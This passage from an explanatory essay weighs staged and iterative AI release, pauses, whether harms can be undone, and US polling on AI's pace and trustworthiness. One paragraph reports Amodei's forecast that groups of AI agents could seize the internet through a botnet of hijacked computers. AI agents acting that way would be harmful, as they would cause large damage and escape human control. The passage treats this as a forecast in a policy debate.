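Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, which avoids part of this problem. The developer makes one system available to gradually larger groups, so what the first users learn still applies when everyone else gets it. Under iterative deployment, the next release may be a different system, to which some of those lessons no longer apply.

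In the same model, if AI improved at half the rate, the average gap would halve and stay there. A six-month pause would cut the user's gap from 4 points to 0.7, but the gap would be back to 3.9 within a year of progress resuming. A pause would have a lasting effect only if people used it to build something that remained useful, such as a better way of testing new AI models.

According to Outlook India, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. The delay would give banks and hospitals time to prepare for attacks if developers warned them what was coming. But if the developer eventually released everything at once, the public would face the sudden jump that iterative deployment is supposed to prevent.

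### Whether the harm can be undone

OpenAI was able to bring back GPT-4o within a day of users' complaints because it still controlled the model. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are on thousands of private computers. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers.

Other harms fall between these two cases. Courts and governments have rerun elections in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia, so even a manipulated vote may have a remedy, though a slow and costly one. Bernardi and colleagues worry more about harms that build on themselves. If AI displaced many workers quickly, for instance, the resulting hardship and unrest could be harder to deal with than the initial job losses.

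Learning through release works best when mistakes are easy to correct, and Amodei fears one that would not be. Singh quotes him as worrying that within six to 12 months a group of agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei has unusual access to advanced models, but this is still only a forecast. If he is right, waiting to see what goes wrong would be reckless.

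Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments would struggle to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have required decades of diplomacy and occasional military force, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI requires no similarly scarce material, and they expect foreign rivals to match the leading models within months. Restricting release would also deprive people of useful tools. They prefer to strengthen society's defences, although they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

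Their argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. A delay of a few months would be enough to fix a known security flaw, even if rivals then caught up. Most of the defences they would rely on instead lack good evidence.

Delay can do permanent harm as well. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, a slowdown would postpone treatments, and some people would die as a result. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how likely a disaster is, how much a delay would reduce that likelihood, and how much good it would postpone, but nobody has reliable figures for any of these.

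### What the public thinks of the pace

Most Americans think that AI is developing too fast. The table compares the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues with a later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*:

| | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
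| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so that poll probably did not offer "not sure" as an option. If Pew had also made its undecided respondents choose, some would presumably have answered "too fast". This makes it hard to tell whether opinion changed between February and October, when several company leaders endorsed a slowdown.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll offered only those two choices, and few people object to being careful. None of these polls included a question about accepting a particular drawback, such as waiting longer for a new medicine.

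In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% more slowly. This fits the record of forecasters, who mostly underestimated AI. But people had to remember what they used to expect, and someone who never thought about AI until last year may not have expected anything. People who are surprised by AI's progress may also still not know what it can do.

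The same poll shows people using AI more without trusting it more. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used it for research rose from 37% to 51%, and for analysing data from 17% to 27%. The share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time stayed at about a fifth. People can sensibly use a tool they don't fully trust if they check the results, though Quinnipiac's Chetan Jaiswal calls this a striking contradiction.

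Flat trust could also be a sign of lag, if AI became more reliable during that year and people did not notice. The poll can't show whether this happened, because it did not compare people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they received. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. However, someone could lose trust in businesses and still think AI's answers are as reliable as before.

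About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they may not expect the government to succeed. In the Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.
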